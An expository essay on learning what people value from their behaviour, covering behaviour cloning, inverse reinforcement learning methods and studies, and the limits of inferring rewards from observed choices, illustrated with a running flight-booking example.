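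A policy cloned from demonstrators with different goals may not be a reasonable compromise between them. For example, suppose a corridor has gold at one end and gems at the other, and one demonstrator always walks towards the gold while the other always walks towards the gems. They start from many different places, so the recordings show both directions at every point along the corridor. A policy cloned from all the data goes each way half the time at every point, so it wanders. Both demonstrators would get more of what they want from a policy that took turns, walking all the way to the gold on one run and all the way to the gems on the next.

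Sheebaelhamd and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy improves on it for one objective without doing worse on another. Even when every demonstrator is Pareto-optimal, the pooled clone may not be. In some tasks, another policy beats it on every objective by at least a third of the highest possible total score, even if the clone has unlimited data. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, but in all three of their simulated tasks with discrete choices, including one about collecting gold and gems, the pooled clone fell short of the best trade-offs however much data it had.

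Training a separate policy for each demonstrator avoids the problem but needs more data from each of them. The MA-BC algorithm shares data selectively. It finds the situations in which two demonstrators acted differently, and in those situations each policy learns only from its own demonstrator. In all other situations, the policies learn from all the demonstrators. MA-BC reached the best trade-offs with less data than separate training.

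This seems a sensible way to treat preferences too, because people can share a procedure for booking flights and still disagree about which flight to book. MA-BC learns a separate policy for each demonstrator, so it preserves those disagreements instead of blending them as ordinary cloning does, but somebody still has to decide whose policy the agent should follow. The basic version also requires each recording to be labelled with the person who made it. Even one person's recordings can seem inconsistent if that person pays for early flights on work trips but takes cheap ones on holiday, and nothing on the screen shows which kind of trip it is.

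Demonstrators also differ in skill. Yang and colleagues train on both good and poor demonstrations by attaching a written label to each action that describes the progress of the task, whether the action was good and how to correct it. The labels come from a program the researchers designed for each task. This works for parking a simulated car, where everyone agrees on what counts as success. Such a program would be much harder to write for choosing a flight on someone else's behalf.

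### Showing the agent what else could have happened

A cloned policy is trained only on the actions the demonstrator took, so it has no evidence of what other actions would have led to. For example, an agent that learns to book flights from successful bookings has never encountered the error message that follows an invalid date. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) presents a method meant to supply this evidence for language-model agents. The method returns to each situation in the demonstrations, has the model propose a few alternative actions, carries them out and records what happens.

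The model learns from these records in two ways. In the first, it learns to predict the page that follows each action, then trains on the demonstrations as usual. This gives it some of what *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, whereas a policy only selects them. In the second, called self-reflection, the model compares the results of the expert's action and an alternative, writes an explanation of why the expert's action was better, and trains on the explanation together with that action. In a shopping task with a $20 budget, for example, the explanation might be that a $30 red shirt costs too much, while the expert's $15 blue one meets both the budget and the style.

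Both methods beat plain cloning on all eight benchmarks with each of three small models. The table gives success rates for one of these models, Llama-3.1-8B, on four of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Cloning | Predicting results | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
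| WebArena-Lite (general websites) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

On WebShop, the new methods did better with an eighth of the demonstrations than cloning did with all of them. Seeing the consequences of alternative actions was essential. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, and then trained on those explanations, its success rate on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such explanations may contain invented facts.

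These results are good evidence that agents need to know what their actions lead to. They are weaker evidence about values, because the tasks state what the user wants, and self-reflection assumes that the expert chose well and has the model supply the reason. With the traveller's booking, the model could open flights A and B, compare the prices, the stop and the arrival times, and write a convincing explanation of why a direct flight is worth £60. But the traveller cared about not being late for a meeting, and nothing on the travel site shows that.

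### Recording people at work

Cloning needs many demonstrations, and employers are well placed to collect them. In April 2026 Meta introduced its Model Capability Initiative. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes it as software that captures US employees' mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional images of their screens. Meta wanted to train agents to use computers more as people do. A spokesperson quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use them".

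More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. By early June, Meta was letting employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month it paused the whole programme after the data became visible across the company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program after it let the whole company*). In September, Business Standard described the programme as suspended (2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

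It hardly matters whose clicks an agent learns from if it only has to learn how drop-down menus work. But Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote in a memo that agents would eventually "primarily do the work", and work includes deciding which message to answer first and when a draft is good enough. Recordings of employees contain thousands of such decisions, which the employees will have made for different reasons. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues warn about this situation. Employees who obtained an exemption would be missing from the data, and others may have worked differently because they knew the software was running.

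Employees also act on other people's priorities. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, describes Lannie Duong, a pharmacist who adjusted medication for patients with chronic conditions, often through an interpreter. Managers tracked the number and length of Duong's appointments, then told Duong to spend less time with patients. The clinic was not training an agent, but if a company trained a policy to copy a pharmacist working under such an instruction, the policy would learn to keep appointments short. The recordings would not show whether the pharmacist thought the patients needed longer.

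## Inferring a reward function from behaviour

A cloned policy does not represent what the pharmacist's appointments were for. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same kind of recording to estimate the demonstrator's goals. It produces a reward function, which scores outcomes or actions, and the agent then searches for actions that score well.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function and a computer finds a policy from it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem, inferring the reward function from behaviour, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted the reward function because they considered it the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task, as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Unlike the network that learned to brake for the dashboard light, an agent whose reward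 function penalizes collisions has a reason to brake for a pedestrian, even on a road the driver never used. But the agent must plan its own actions, so it has to know or learn what they lead to.

### When the demonstrator never makes a mistake

Ng and Russell began with a demonstrator who always acts optimally. Let *R* be a list of rewards, one for each state the task can be in. Let *P*₁ be a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the demonstrator acts, and let *P*ₐ be the same table for some other action. Rewards that come later count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 at each step. Someone who copies the demonstrator from each state onwards then collects, on average, the totals

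*V* = (*I* − γ*P*₁)⁻¹ *R*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The demonstrator is optimal if and only if

(*P*₁ − *P*ₐ) *V* ≥ 0

for every other action *a*. In words, the demonstrator's action must lead to situations that are at least as good, on average, as those any other action leads to. The booking of flight B is a single choice, so the condition reduces to the earlier inequality, *d* + *t* + *a* ≥ 60.

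A reward of zero in every state also satisfies the condition. It would describe a traveller for whom any flight is as good as any other, whatever the price. To rule out such answers, Ng and Russell looked for rewards that put the demonstrator's action as far ahead of the next best as possible, while limiting the size of the rewards. They also favoured rewards that are zero in most states, because those are simpler. These rules are sensible, but like FlashFill's ranking, they are assumptions about which answers are likely, and the demonstrator's behaviour provides no evidence for them.

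Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to do without the true reward function. They assumed that reward is a weighted sum of known features,

*R* = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … ,

where each φ measures a feature, such as the price or whether a flight is direct, and each θ is the weight the demonstrator gives it. If the agent's behaviour produces the same average total of every feature as the demonstrator's, it must also earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. Suppose that over ten trips the traveller took eight direct flights and spent £2,200. An agent that also takes eight direct flights and spends £2,200 does exactly as well by the traveller's own standards, provided that those standards concern only price and directness.

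That proviso matters because the traveller might accept stopovers on holiday but not on the way to work. An agent could then match both totals and still put the stopovers on the wrong trips. Somebody would have to include the purpose of the trip among the features to prevent this.

### Allowing for inconsistent choices

People don't choose optimally every time. A traveller who usually pays for direct flights may one day take the cheap one, and no single set of weights would then make every choice strictly best. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) handles this with a probabilistic model of the demonstrator. Many patterns of behaviour match the demonstrator's feature totals, and the method picks the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one, to add as few assumptions as possible beyond what the recordings support.

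For a single choice, this leads to the formula

P(*i*) = exp(*R*(*i*)) / Σ exp(*R*(*j*)).

Here P(*i*) is the probability that the person chooses option *i*, and *R*(*i*) is the reward that option gives them. The function exp raises *e*, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The sum runs over every available option *j*, including *i*, and makes the probabilities add up to 1. An option's probability relative to the others' therefore rises exponentially with its reward. The person chooses almost at random between two options with nearly the same reward, but nearly always takes one that is far better. Doubling every reward makes the choices more predictable, so the scale of the rewards also reflects how consistent the person is.

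For the flights, let the reward be −0.02 per pound of the price, plus *d* if the flight is direct. *d* was in pounds in the earlier inequality, but here it is in units of reward, and dividing by 0.02 converts it to pounds. Flight A costs £180 and has a reward of −3.6. Flight B costs £240 and has a reward of −4.8 + *d*.

If the traveller doesn't care about stops, *d* is 0 and the probability of booking B is

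exp(−4.8) / (exp(−4.8) + exp(−3.6)) = 0.23.

If *d* is 2.4, meaning the traveller would pay £120 to avoid a stop, flight B has a reward of −2.4 and the probability of booking it is 0.77. The traveller is therefore about 3.3 times as likely to book B if *d* is 2.4 as if it is 0. An agent that initially considered these two values equally likely should now consider 2.4 about 3.3 times as likely as 0.

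Each booking of flight B multiplies the odds by about 3.3. If the traveller meets the same pair of flights again and books B each time, the odds rise from 3.3 to 1 after one booking to 11 to 1 after two and 37 to 1 after three, so an agent that started at 50% would reach 77%, 92% and 97%. A booking of flight A divides the odds by the same factor, cancelling one booking of B. This arithmetic treats each booking as a fresh decision, so a traveller who rebooks the same flight out of habit gives the agent less evidence than it implies.

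The strength of the evidence also depends on the price, because an expensive choice reveals more than a cheap one.

| Extra cost of the direct flight | Chance of booking it if *d* = 0 | Chance of booking it if *d* = 2.4 | Shift in the odds from one booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| £60 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| £120 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 6.0 |
| £200 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 9.3 |

Booking a direct flight at no extra cost is weak evidence that a traveller prefers direct flights, since half of those with no preference would book it too. Turning one down would be much stronger evidence, shifting the odds by a factor of 6 towards *d* = 0.

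### One best estimate or a range of them

So far *d* has had only two possible values. The maximum-entropy method searches all values for the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. If the traveller met flights A and B five times and booked B four times, the best-fitting *d* gives B a probability of 0.8, which makes *d* about 2.6, or £129. The fitted model predicts direct flights exactly as often as the traveller booked them, so the method is a form of feature matching that allows for randomness.

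With only one booking the search breaks down. The probability of booking B keeps rising as *d* rises, so the best fit is a traveller who would pay any sum to avoid a stop. The method needs some other reason to prefer moderate values, and in 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied one by combining the demonstrator's actions with prior knowledge. Their result is a probability for every candidate reward function,

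P(*R* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *R*) × P(*R*),

where *D* is the demonstrations, P(*R*) is how plausible the reward function was before anyone saw them, and P(*D* | *R*) is how probable they would be if it were true. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose the agent knows that about 30% of travellers have a *d* of 2.4 and the rest have a *d* of 0. One booking of flight B raises the 30% to 59%, and three raise it to 94%.

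The Bayesian form suits an agent acting for one person because it tracks how unsure the agent should be. At 59%, the agent would do better to check with the traveller than to spend £60 on a guess. But the calculation compares only the explanations it includes. If the agent also considers a traveller who doesn't mind stops but gives a reward of 2.4 to arriving before noon, even ten bookings of flight B would leave the two explanations equally likely. Choosing flight D over flight C on the next trip would shift the odds by a factor of 11 towards punctuality.

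### From one choice to a whole task

Most demonstrations contain many actions, and some of them are worthwhile only because of what they lead to. Ticking a box for direct flights earns the traveller nothing by itself. For a sequence of actions, the formula therefore uses *Q*(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* plus the value of the situations it is likely to lead to. The policy becomes

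π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *b*)),

where the sum runs over every action *b* available in that situation.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) explains how software finds the weights. The software starts with a guess, works out how a person with those weights would behave, and adds up the features that behaviour would produce. It then raises the weight of any feature the demonstrator obtained more of than predicted, lowers the weight of any they obtained less of, and repeats the process until the totals match. The method's name reflects a correction to the 2008 version, which counted randomness in the outcomes of actions as well as in the choice of actions. This biased the model towards gambles in uncertain environments, so the later version counts only randomness in the person's choices.

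Gleave and Toyer reported in 2022 that researchers had extended the maximum-entropy approach to simulated robots with many moving parts, but had demonstrated the Bayesian approach only in fairly simple environments. Both approaches model a person who is just doing the task, whereas *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* models the person and the robot as partners in a game where both try to maximise the person's reward.

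### Learning altruism from a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to test whether an agent can learn altruism by observing people. Altruism here means giving up something of one's own to help someone else. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as white and 110 as Latino. Earlier research had found Latinos more collectivist on average, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

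Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a chef makes onion soup and earns 10 points for each bowl delivered within a 60-second round. Two chefs worked on separate sides of a kitchen. In the first round, the participant's onions were close to the stove. The other chef had much further to walk, and signalled for help whenever it passed the bridge between the two sides empty-handed. Participants did not know that this chef was a bot. They could leave an onion on the bridge for it, but this took time they could have spent making soup.

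Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and white participants shared 0.14. In the second round participants moved to the harder side, where half played with a bot that shared its onions and half with one that did not. They returned to the easier side for the third round. Those whose bot had shared gave away significantly more onions than in the first round, while the others hardly changed.

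The researchers applied IRL to the first round only. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it down. In 476 sequences, the participant gave the onion away. A neural network turned a description of each moment into a reward, and training adjusted the network until an agent pursuing that reward moved around the kitchen much as the participants had. The researchers trained one reward function on each group. For comparison, they trained two more, one on only the sequences in which people shared and one on only those in which they did not.

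The researchers chose the nine features in the description by hand. Five covered where the chef was standing or facing. The other four were whether the chef had an onion, whether there were onions in the pot, whether there was an onion on the bridge, and whether the other chef had an onion. The learned reward for the last two was higher for the Latino group than for the white group. The learned reward for onions in the pot was high for both groups, as expected in a game about making soup.

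Oliveira and colleagues compared the reward functions by dividing the average reward along a path that ends in sharing by the average reward along a path that ends in cooking. This ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino participants, both in the original kitchen and in six new layouts that changed how far a chef had to walk to help.

### From onions to money

The more ambitious test was a new game about money. The agent starts with 5 units and another agent with 2. Each loses 1 or 2 units at every step. From time to time both receive a salary: 5, 10 or 15 units for the agent and only 2 for the other. At each step, the agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit.

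A reward for onions doesn't apply to this game, so the researchers replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" with "I have the resource", but kept the learned values. They also added a penalty of 1 for running out of money.

| Agent trained on | Reward when the other agent has money | Reward when it has money itself |
|---|---|---|
| Only sequences without sharing | 0 | 1 |
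| White participants | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino participants | 0.27 | 1 |
| Only sequences with sharing | 1 | 1 |

The agent with the Latino participants' values donated more often than the one with the white participants' values. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out.

This does show an advantage of reward functions over cloned policies. A policy cloned from the cooking game would produce movements around a kitchen, which don't help an agent decide whether to donate. A reward for other people having what they need can guide actions that no demonstrator took. But the researchers, not the agent, made the connection between an onion in someone's hands and money in their account. Once they had made it, an agent with 0.27 in that column was very likely to donate more than one with 0.08. Recognizing a value in a new situation is a large part of learning it, and the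 researchers did this for the agent. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge this, and name learning such general features as a direction for future research.

The researchers also didn't ask the participants to play the donation game, so there is no human result to compare with the agents' donations, and it is unknown whether the Latino participants would have given more. They might not have, because people's generosity depends on how they understand a situation. The researchers cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently when the instructions described it in terms of a local tradition of gifts. In the experiment's third round, a minute of help from a bot was also enough to change how much people shared, so a reward function learned from the first round may describe how people treat a stranger who has done nothing for them yet.

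It is also hard to tell what the learned numbers represent. Participants received a flat payment of about $2, so giving up points cost them no money. Some may have shared because they cared about the other player, others because they took the signal as an instruction, and others because they cared little about the score. The study did not record participants' beliefs or intentions, and all three motives lead to the same kind of number in the reward function.

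Part of the gap between the two groups, 0.08 against 0.27, could reflect gender. Men shared more than women, by about twice the difference between Latino and white participants, and women made up 78% of the white group but only 52% of the Latino group. Latino participants still shared more after the researchers controlled for gender, age and politics, but the researchers trained the reward functions on each group's recordings without those adjustments.

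Group averages are a poor guide for an agent that serves one person. The groups' averages differed by 0.10 onions, less than half the standard deviation within either group, so many white participants shared more than many Latino participants. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, suggested in a University of Washington announcement that a company could fine-tune a model on a culture's values before deploying it in that culture. The experiment doesn't come close to supporting that proposal, but it is good evidence that IRL can detect a difference in behaviour and express it in a form that people can inspect and reuse.

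### Separating what a value means from how much it matters

In the cooking game, people decided after the fact that certain weights amounted to altruism. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a list of named values instead. Their method learns what each value means in a particular setting, then how much weight each person gives it. They define a person's value system as that person's ranking of the options based on those weights.

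In their example, a driver chooses between two routes and cares about efficiency and sustainability. The route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, so the totals are

city: 2 × (−1.8) + (−2.0) = −5.6

motorway: 2 × (−2.1) + (−1.2) = −5.4

and the driver takes the motorway. Someone who knew only that the driver cared more about efficiency would have predicted the city route. An agent therefore needs the weights as well as the order of importance, and those weights make sense only alongside the scale on which it measures each value.

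The method learns what each value means from experts, who compare pairs of routes and indicate how much better one is than the other by that value alone. Demonstrations would be a poor source for this, because a person who always takes the best option never reveals how they rank the rest. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce the comparisons, using the same exponential formula as the flight example. IRL then uses these scores to estimate a particular person's weights from their behaviour.

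Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated people whose weights they knew. In a firefighting task, the values were professionalism and proximity, their term for saving as many lives as possible even under dangerous conditions. The method recovered every firefighter's weights to within about 0.002.

The weights of drivers on a map of Shanghai were harder to infer. One simulated driver gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45, although the routes it chose with these weights were practically the same as the driver's. Roads that save time on this map usually save fuel too, so a driver in a hurry takes much the same routes as one who cares about the environment. An agent with these estimates would drive well in Shanghai despite being wrong about its user's values. If the user moved somewhere where faster routes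 use more fuel, the agent might make detours to save fuel.

These tests were also easier than real use would be. The researchers gave the algorithm each simulated person's complete policy instead of a sample of trips, and the people followed fixed weights by design. The method assumes that everyone involved agrees on what each value means. It also relies on experts to judge 7,000 pairs for each value on the map and 10,000 in the firefighting task. For our traveller, somebody would have to add consideration for other people's time to the list of values, then judge which itineraries show more of it. Separating what a value means from how much weight it gets is still useful, because a user can correct each independently, by telling the agent "that isn't what I mean by sustainable" or "I care less about sustainability than you think".

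### What people leave undisturbed

Sometimes an agent arrives after the person has finished acting. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) describes a robot that Alice has asked to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way, and Alice forgot to mention that the robot shouldn't break it. But she has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is intact. That would be surprising if she didn't care about it, so the robot can infer that it should go around.

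The method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, is a form of maximum-entropy IRL in which the whole demonstration is missing except for its last moment. It computes

P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ P(*past* | θ),

where *s*₀ is the state of the room when the robot arrives, θ is a candidate set of weights for Alice, and the sum runs over every sequence of actions by Alice that could have ended in *s*₀. It then looks for the weights that make the room as the robot found it most probable. If Alice were indifferent to vases, many of the likely pasts would end with a broken one.

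Shah and colleagues tried this in small simulated rooms. The robot avoided the vase, as well as a toy train that would break if stepped on. In a room with apple trees and a basket holding two apples, the robot received no instructions, but it inferred that Alice wanted apples in the basket and picked more. In another room, one of Alice's two batteries was missing and the train was running. The robot put the remaining battery into the train when it needed power. Two other methods, which penalize changes to the room, let the train stop unless the instructions mentioned it. The robot also wrongly inferred that Alice disliked batteries, because the room would look almost the same whether she wanted the train running or wanted fewer batteries.

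The robot broke a vase in one test. An intact object is evidence that a person cares about it only if the person had a real chance to disturb it, and this vase was far from any path Alice would have taken. The robot did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then had to consider routes that would have passed the vase.

The inference also depends on how long the robot believes Alice has been there. The longer the vase has survived, the more likely Alice was being careful. With the apples, a longer time suggests she cared less, because someone who picked only two in a hundred steps can't have wanted them much. The researchers had to supply the features by hand and tell the robot exactly how the room worked. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed both requirements by training networks to describe the state and to simulate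 actions backwards. Its algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as another choice a person has made, so the same formula applies to it as to a booking. For example, a spotless carpet in a busy house suggests that people have chosen to walk around it.

An agent on a computer has plenty of this kind of evidence before anyone starts recording. An accountant's folders show which suppliers' invoices should be kept separate. Our traveller's calendar might show that the half hour before every meeting stayed free for months while the time around it filled up. That would be better evidence than the booking of flight B that the traveller doesn't want to keep people waiting, and it would apply to taxis as well as flights. But the agent would have to know how the calendar works, just as the robot had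 to know how the train worked. If the software adds those gaps by default, they show only that nobody changed the setting.

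## Why behaviour alone does not settle what someone values

Another year of the traveller's calendar wouldn't show whether the free half hours came from consideration or from a default setting. An agent can resolve some ambiguities like this by seeing the person in different circumstances, but others would remain even if it knew what the person would do in every possible situation.

### Reasons that always occur together

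Ten bookings of flight B couldn't show whether the traveller was paying to avoid a stop or to arrive before noon. Even a thousand varied bookings couldn't show this if every direct flight the traveller took arrived before noon and every flight they turned down had a stop and arrived later. Using the formula for noisy choice, the agent would estimate *d* + *t* precisely, where *d* is the reward for flying direct and *t* is the reward for arriving before noon, but it couldn't estimate *d* and *t* separately.

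This can happen because an airline schedules its direct flights in the morning. The agent would learn more about the division from a single choice like the one between flights C and D, but the traveller may not face that choice until the agent has to make it for them.

Sometimes the other reason isn't in the recording. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that when a model leaves out something relevant, the learned reward can absorb the person's beliefs and constraints. Suppose an employer pays for the traveller's tickets, so the traveller ignores the price, and flying direct is worth a reward of 1 to them. They will choose flight B over flight A 73% of the time. An agent that assumes every pound spent lowers their reward by 0.02 needs a reward for flying direct of *d* = 2.2 to explain this, and concludes that they would pay £110 to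 avoid a stop. If spending a pound of their own money does lower their reward by 0.02, they would pay only £50. When the agent books their next holiday, it will spend an extra £60 on a direct flight, which is more than they would want to pay.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

Suppose the agent knows exactly how likely the person is to take each action in each situation. To explain this behaviour, it has to estimate the person's rewards, how heavily they discount the future, and what they believe each action will lead to. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for counting these unknowns. With 10 situations and 3 actions in each, the agent has to estimate 321 unknowns from only 20 independent numbers.

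Researchers usually narrow the possible explanations by assuming that they know the person's beliefs and how the person discounts future rewards. Several reward functions still fit the behaviour, and no method can choose between them from that behaviour alone. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that reward functions that produce the same behaviour also produce the same data.

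*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes to a reward function leave behaviour the same. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't affect which actions are best. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't either, provided every task takes the same number of steps. Otherwise, a bonus of 1 for each step would encourage an agent to drag the task out.

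A less obvious change is potential shaping, which gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*) and replaces the reward *R* with

*R*′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where *s*′ is the situation that follows action *a*, and γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. Whatever the formula adds for reaching a situation, it takes away again when the person moves on. Consider two accountants who can check an invoice before paying it. Paying without checking earns less on average because some invoices are fraudulent.

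| Step | First accountant's reward | Second accountant's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Check the invoice | 0 | 4 |
| Pay it after checking | 10 | 6 |
| Pay it without checking | 2 | 2 |

Setting Φ to 4 for a checked invoice and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, turns the first column of rewards into the second. Checking and then paying earns both accountants 10 in total, and paying without checking earns them 2, so they behave identically. But the first accountant treats checking only as a means of paying the right people, while the second gets some satisfaction from the checking itself. This difference matters to anyone who wants to understand the accountants, but an agent processing their invoices could safely ignore it, as long as it discounted the future as they do.

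Other ambiguities can do harm. People choose an action before knowing how it will turn out, so their behaviour depends on the average reward over the possible outcomes. Suppose one traveller loses 10 units of reward for each missed connection and doesn't otherwise mind stops, while another loses 1 unit for every stop, whether or not they make the connection. If 10% of connections fail, both lose an average of 1 unit per stop and make the same bookings. In a snowy week when half of all connections fail, the first traveller loses an average of 5 units per stop, while the second still loses 1. An agent that had attributed the second reward function to the first traveller would book a stopover for them in the snow.

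Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. A reward function can fit the recordings perfectly and still assign almost any average reward to an action whose consequences differ from those in the recordings. The proof applies when rewards can depend on outcomes as well as on actions, which is surely true of people. The result undercuts one of the main reasons for learning reward functions, Ng and Russell's hope that these functions would transfer to new conditions.

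If conditions stay the same, the ambiguity is mostly harmless, because all the reward functions that fit lead to equally good behaviour. *What is narrow value learning?* distinguishes producing the behaviour people want in a limited domain from working out the values behind it so that an agent can judge unfamiliar situations. An agent that books the same monthly trip needs only the first. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that an inferred reward can be a good basis for imitation without matching the demonstrator's real intentions. The inferred reward becomes a problem when someone treats it as a description of what the demonstrator cares about.

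### When people make mistakes

The ambiguities described so far arise even if people choose well or err only at random. But people also make systematic mistakes, and to help them, an agent has to separate what they wanted from their mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an agent can't do this by observation alone.

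They begin by treating behaviour as the product of two things, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which is the person's way of turning wants into actions:

π = *p*(*R*).

The planner contains all of the person's good sense and biases. The agent sees only the policy, π, and has to work out both the planner, *p*, and the reward function, *R*. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to make 12 and having to name them. For any reward function, there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. Here are four explanations of the traveller's bookings, and what an agent would do if it accepted each one.

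| What the traveller wants | How the traveller chooses | What the agent would do for them |
|---|---|---|
| To be on time and save money | Sensibly, with some mistakes | Book punctual, cheap flights and avoid the mistakes |
| To be late and waste money | By reliably picking what they want least | Book late, expensive flights |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine that ignores their wants | Anything at all |
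| To do exactly what they do | Perfectly | Repeat every booking, mistakes included |

All four predict the same bookings. Armstrong and Mindermann find this ambiguity even when they assume that the agent knows the policy perfectly, so more recordings wouldn't help. Watching the person in many different environments can resolve other kinds of ambiguity, but not necessarily this one. Whatever the agent does, its loss under at least one of the reward functions it can't rule out will be at least half the worst possible loss.

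The usual scientific preference for simpler explanations does not rule out the last two in the table, even though they seem contrived beside the first. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that generates it. The last two explanations add very little to that program. One adds an instruction to ignore all wants, and the other adds a reward of 1 for doing whatever the program does. Both are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

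The explanation that the traveller wants to be late poses a separate problem. A programmer could turn the sensible explanation into this one just by putting a minus sign in front of the wants and another in front of the planner. That adds a few symbols at most, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what the traveller wants from its exact opposite.

The argument's final premise is that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. A full account of someone's mistakes would need a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The account would have to specify how strong this bias is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how much it affects the particular person. Armstrong and Mindermann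 also say that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating values from mistakes, despite centuries of interest.

This premise is the weakest part of the argument. The sensible explanation may be very long, but so may every other program that generates human behaviour, and if people's minds work by pursuing wants imperfectly, the sensible explanation could be the shortest. The argument may also prove too much, because a similar one could be made about physics. A contrived theory could start with an empty universe and have a single law that lists everything that ever happens, yet few people conclude that physicists can't use simplicity to find the laws of nature. One answer is that a contrived theory can still predict events correctly, whereas an agent that serves the wrong wants does real damage.

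Even if the final premise fails, simplicity doesn't rule out the explanation that the traveller wants to be late, which is about as simple as the sensible one. In practice, a designer can easily rule it out by assuming that people aren't perverse. Less extreme explanations would survive, such as that someone chooses sensibly about prices and perversely about airlines, and each would need another assumption. The designer has to supply these assumptions because the recordings don't contain them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative assumptions, and point out that people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree, so they must already share many of them.

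### How accurate an account of human error has to be

Modest assumptions about how people decide may be enough to infer their values from their behaviour. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. On this view, rebooking last month's flight out of habit is a reasonable way to avoid an hour of comparing flights. An agent that assumed this would expect some mistakes more than others, and would give more weight to decisions the traveller had thought about for longer. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores another approach, in which an agent that knows what a person wants in some tasks learns how they tend to go wrong there and corrects for that in others.

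No account of how a person's values lead to their choices will be exactly right, so it matters how much a wrong one distorts what the agent infers. Suppose a traveller would pay £100 on the day of a flight to avoid a stop. When they book a month ahead, they give the future discomfort only half its weight, so they accept the stop to save £60. An agent that assumes they weigh the future fully will conclude that avoiding a stop is worth less than £60 to them.

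Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistaken assumptions the standard models can tolerate. A model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. The noisy model that Ramachandran and Amir used tolerates many more. If the agent only needs to identify the best actions, the noise can follow almost any pattern as long as people choose those actions most often. If the agent needs to rank every possible policy correctly, it can be wrong only about how much noise there is. Neither model tolerates a wrong assumption about discounting or about what actions lead to. These results require the learned reward to give exactly the right answer, so a slightly wrong assumption might still do little damage in practice.

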